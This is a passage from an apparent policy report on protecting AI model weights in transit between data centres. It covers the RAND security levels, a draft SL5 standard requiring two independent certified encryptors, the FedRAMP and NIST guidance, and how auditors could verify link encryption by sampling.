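A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research organization, sets out five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers a developer can withstand. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and recommends benchmarks for each level. *Security*, a talk by the lead of a group working on the highest level, describes SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as protection against a state that has made the developer a priority target.

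The leading laboratories don't publish their security levels, so the speaker gave a personal estimate that most were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

The most specific requirements for inter-site links come from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. This preliminary draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It has three main rules for sites that exchange data:

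- Traffic must pass through two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it.
- Each encryptor needs at least Level 3 certification under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for testing cryptographic equipment.
- The machines that handle the weights must be in a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.

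None of the five operators has publicly shown that it meets the first two rules. AWS comes closest, with two layers of encryption between regions, but it doesn't say whether the layers come from different suppliers. Google reports only Level 1 validation for the encryption in ALTS.

The third rule would stop most of the training methods that need these links. Even the 1.7 Gb/s stream in the simulation by Douillard and colleagues would carry a full copy of the weights out of the facility every 24 steps, which is the kind of transfer the limit is meant to prevent. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could synchronize a reinforcement learning job by moving drives between them once a day. At 20 seconds per step, the sites would train separately for 4,320 steps at a time, almost nine times the 500-step interval in the earlier example.

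Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance connection can withstand such an attacker, even with several certified encryptors in series, and ask for evidence that might change the rule. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, but according to the draft, their contributions are not endorsements. Their involvement also doesn't commit either company to following it.

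RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design for data centers that only run finished models. The design relies partly on data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A diode suits a site that receives a model and should never send it out, but it can't carry an all-reduce, in which every site has to both send and receive.

Another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), extends the levels to research ideas and design methods. Link encryption does less to protect these, because a thief can learn some of the ideas from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

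### US government rules

The US government's FedRAMP program requires cloud services that handle sensitive federal data to protect it against both disclosure and alteration. Cloudaware's *SC-8(1) Cryptographic Protection (L)(M)(H)* reproduces this requirement, which applies when a provider chooses encryption to protect data in transit. Optical equipment that runs AES in plain counter mode would protect only against disclosure. The requirement applies to transmission in general, so it covers links between sites without setting special rules for them.

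NIST is also working on guidance for AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July, covers the computing environment, meaning how people access and manage the machines and how the machines compute and store data. The draft leaves the site perimeter, buildings, supply chain and staff to a separate project. Its model of a data center includes NVLink within a rack and an InfiniBand-type network between racks, both of which are inside one site.

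More specific rules may follow. NIST's agenda for a July workshop (2026) includes talks on an SL3 standard from RAND and on a wider security framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that works with AI companies. For now, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adapting an established baseline, as Thiergart and colleagues did with NIST's general security controls.

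### What an outsider can verify

The public can verify very little of what operators say about their encryption. NIST publishes the certificates of cryptographic products that have passed FIPS testing, so anyone can check whether a named product has one. But most operators don't name the product they use on their long-distance links, and a certificate doesn't show that the encryption is turned on.

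Customers can see somewhat more, because AWS offers a tool that records whether each traffic flow in a customer's private network is encrypted by the Nitro cards, the application, or both. In its stricter mode, the tool blocks flows that it classifies as unencrypted. However, it bases this classification on AWS's knowledge of its own hardware and services. For some connections to AWS services, the tool treats traffic on port 443, the usual port for TLS, as encrypted without inspecting the packets. It also doesn't enforce encryption on traffic routed through Cloud WAN, one of the three services that connect regions. Customers therefore still rely on AWS's statements about encryption on the fiber.

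A carrier that leases fiber to an operator could learn more by tapping its own cable. It could distinguish MACsec frames from ordinary Ethernet by their EtherType, but it couldn't find out who holds the keys or what happens to the traffic after decryption. The carrier is also one of the parties the encryption is meant to keep out, so it is an awkward choice of inspector.

An independent auditor with access to the operator's equipment could check much more, including the router settings, the key records and the packets on the fiber. Checking every link would be slow, but a random sample can reveal a widespread problem. On a route with 20,000 links, the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one unencrypted link depends on how many there are:

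| Unencrypted links | Links the auditor has to check |
|---|---|
| 200 (1%) | About 300 |
| 20 (0.1%) | About 2,800 |
| 1 | 19,000 |

Sampling is a good way to detect a policy that the operator never carried out, but it is likely to miss a single forgotten link. To find such a link, the auditor would need automatic records from every router, along with spot checks to confirm that the records are accurate. The records also have to cover the whole period under review, because a link with a fail-open setting can pass an inspection and later carry plaintext.

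Who would appoint the auditor depends on how AI developers' security is checked. RAND has outlined three models: mandatory government standards for high-risk developers, government authorization for developers that sell to federal agencies, and an industry group that certifies its members. A fourth option is for companies to regulate themselves with more technical help and intelligence from the government. Under any of these, an auditor could examine the keys and settings in confidence and publish only whether every inter-site link met the standard, so the operator wouldn't have to reveal its network to an attacker.
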